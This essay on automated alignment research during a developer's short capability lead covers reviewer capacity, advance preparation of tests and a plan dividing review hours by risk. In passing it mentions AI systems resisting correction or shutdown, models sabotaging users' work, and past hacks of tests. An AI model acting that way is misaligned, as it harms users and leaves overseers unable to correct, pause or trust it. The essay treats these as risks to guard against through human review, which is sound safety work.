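*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research. The claim is that a lack of capable researchers holds alignment back, so more capable AI systems will bring more alignment progress as well as more danger. The paper argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity, which does not automatically grow with the models' abilities.

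This reply is partly right, since extra agents add no checked research once reviewers are fully occupied. But a developer could have plenty of reviewers and still fail to use their work. Suppose reviewers confirm in the third week that a new training method reduces deception, but the team that trains the production model does not adopt it until the tenth. The developer loses seven weeks of a four-month lead, even though the research and the review both went well.

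Finnveden also thought institutions could fail. A developer would have to give up its most valuable work, and possibly revenue, while competitors were catching up. He found it easy to imagine well-intentioned people making catastrophic mistakes in carrying out the plan. Thieves could also end the lead at once by stealing the model.

It is hard to say whether institutions or reviewers would limit checked research more, because the two overlap. If a developer hires too few reviewers, or lets nobody outside the company see its evidence, that institutional problem causes a shortage of review. For research on small models, where experiments are quick and cheap, review and the choice of problems seem the most likely limits inside a well-run developer. Chips and running time may matter as much for results that require large training runs.

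### Preparing before the lead begins

In First Proof's second round, much of the human work came before the AI started. Abouzaid and colleagues spent March to May preparing for 24 hours of AI work and two days of refereeing. Among other things, they tried the problems on existing models and discarded two of the problems as a result. A developer that began this kind of preparation only after gaining its lead could spend most of the four months on it.

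#### Training reviewers

A new reviewer who needs three months of training and starts on the first day of a four-month lead has one month left to review, or 160 hours instead of 640. Experienced reviewers would also lose time to teaching. If the developer trained 100 extra people beforehand, it would start with twice the capacity.

Practice on papers with planted errors would show which reviewers find them and which tools help. It could also reveal the kind of drift Schipper noticed. Schipper wrote down four things before reading any of the reports and used a script to compare the scores. These steps are easier to arrange in advance than during an emergency.

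Africa recommends that funders stop paying for people who mainly carry out specified experiments, and instead invest in senior researchers with good judgement and in tools that let each of them direct more work. It expresses low confidence in the advice to hire many such people. That kind of judgement also takes years to develop, so a developer cannot acquire much of it during the lead.

#### Building tests

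If each new test takes 120 hours to build and repair, 100 tests take 12,000 hours. That is almost a fifth of the hours available in the four-month lead, and the developer could do the work earlier. Finnveden similarly argues that it would help to have well-defined research problems ready if large numbers of AI workers suddenly became available.

Tests go out of date, though. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes that researchers have to select new benchmark questions for each model, because the old ones are too easy for more capable models. A developer could keep the method for building a test, the unsolved examples and the record of past hacks, and set aside some hours to revise the rest. The same paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, so a developer with many benchmarks would still need reviewers.

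Carlsmith expects companies to have strong commercial reasons to solve similar evaluation problems in biology, physics and computer science. Their methods could help evaluate alignment experiments that resemble ordinary science, but would probably help less with conceptual work.

#### Deciding what people must review

The developer could also agree in advance on which results need human review. The following plan would divide the 64,000 hours according to how much harm a mistake could do.

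| Result | Number | Review by people | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final safety decision depends on it | 200 | Two reviewers, 60 hours each | 24,000 |
| It changes how the developer trains or monitors its main model | 1,500 | 12 hours | 18,000 |
| Anything else | about 142,000 | AI review, and a random sample of 500 at 12 hours each | 6,000 |

This leaves 16,000 hours for choosing problems, repairing tests and writing the overall assessment. The last row is the weak point, because if 50 of the 500 sampled results were unsound, the rest would include around 14,000 unsound results, and nobody would know which ones. The developer would therefore need a rule that nobody may use an unsampled result in a safety decision until a person has reviewed it and any unreviewed results it depends on.

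The developer should make these rules before competitors start to catch up. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation that found people stop double-checking a system after its first few outputs prove correct. Pressure from competitors would give a team another reason to stop. The rules could name the person who may grant an exception and require that person to record why. Theft could end the lead early, so reviewers should start with the results the developer would most need if it had to make a decision the following week.

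### The risks of skipping review

A developer that is running out of time may be tempted to use results that nobody has reviewed. Suppose its safety argument depends on 20 results, each of which has a 95% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is only 36%:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Without review, the argument would probably contain an error. If reviewers caught 70% of the errors, and the developer replaced the rejected results with others that had passed the same review, the chance that the argument contained no errors would rise to about 73%. Even careful review would leave considerable doubt about the argument because it has so many essential parts.

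How much an error matters depends on whether the developer can undo it. If a training method doesn't work on a test model, the team can go back to the old method and lose only a few days, so it would be reasonable to try many such methods without review. It is much more dangerous to rely on an unreviewed result when deciding to let a model run its own monitoring or train its successor. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a developer could unknowingly deploy a misaligned system, and that mistake might be impossible to undo. Lermen points out that a system far more capable than people might resist correction, so the developer could no longer count on retraining it, pausing it or going back to an earlier model.

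Waiting for review is also risky. If a less careful competitor catches up in the meantime, the developer's caution may achieve little, and some of the unread results might have prevented a disaster. This is a good reason to spend reviewers' hours where mistakes are hardest to reverse, but it doesn't justify treating unread results as evidence of safety, because the competitor's progress doesn't make them more likely to be true.

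The developer could also try to get more time. Finnveden thinks an agreement among developers or governments to slow down could be extremely valuable, and that automated research might help bring one about by producing demonstrations of danger. Those demonstrations would be among the easiest results to check. If agents found a situation in which a widely used model reliably sabotaged its users' work, a rival company or a government could reproduce it within days, without reading anything else the agents had written.
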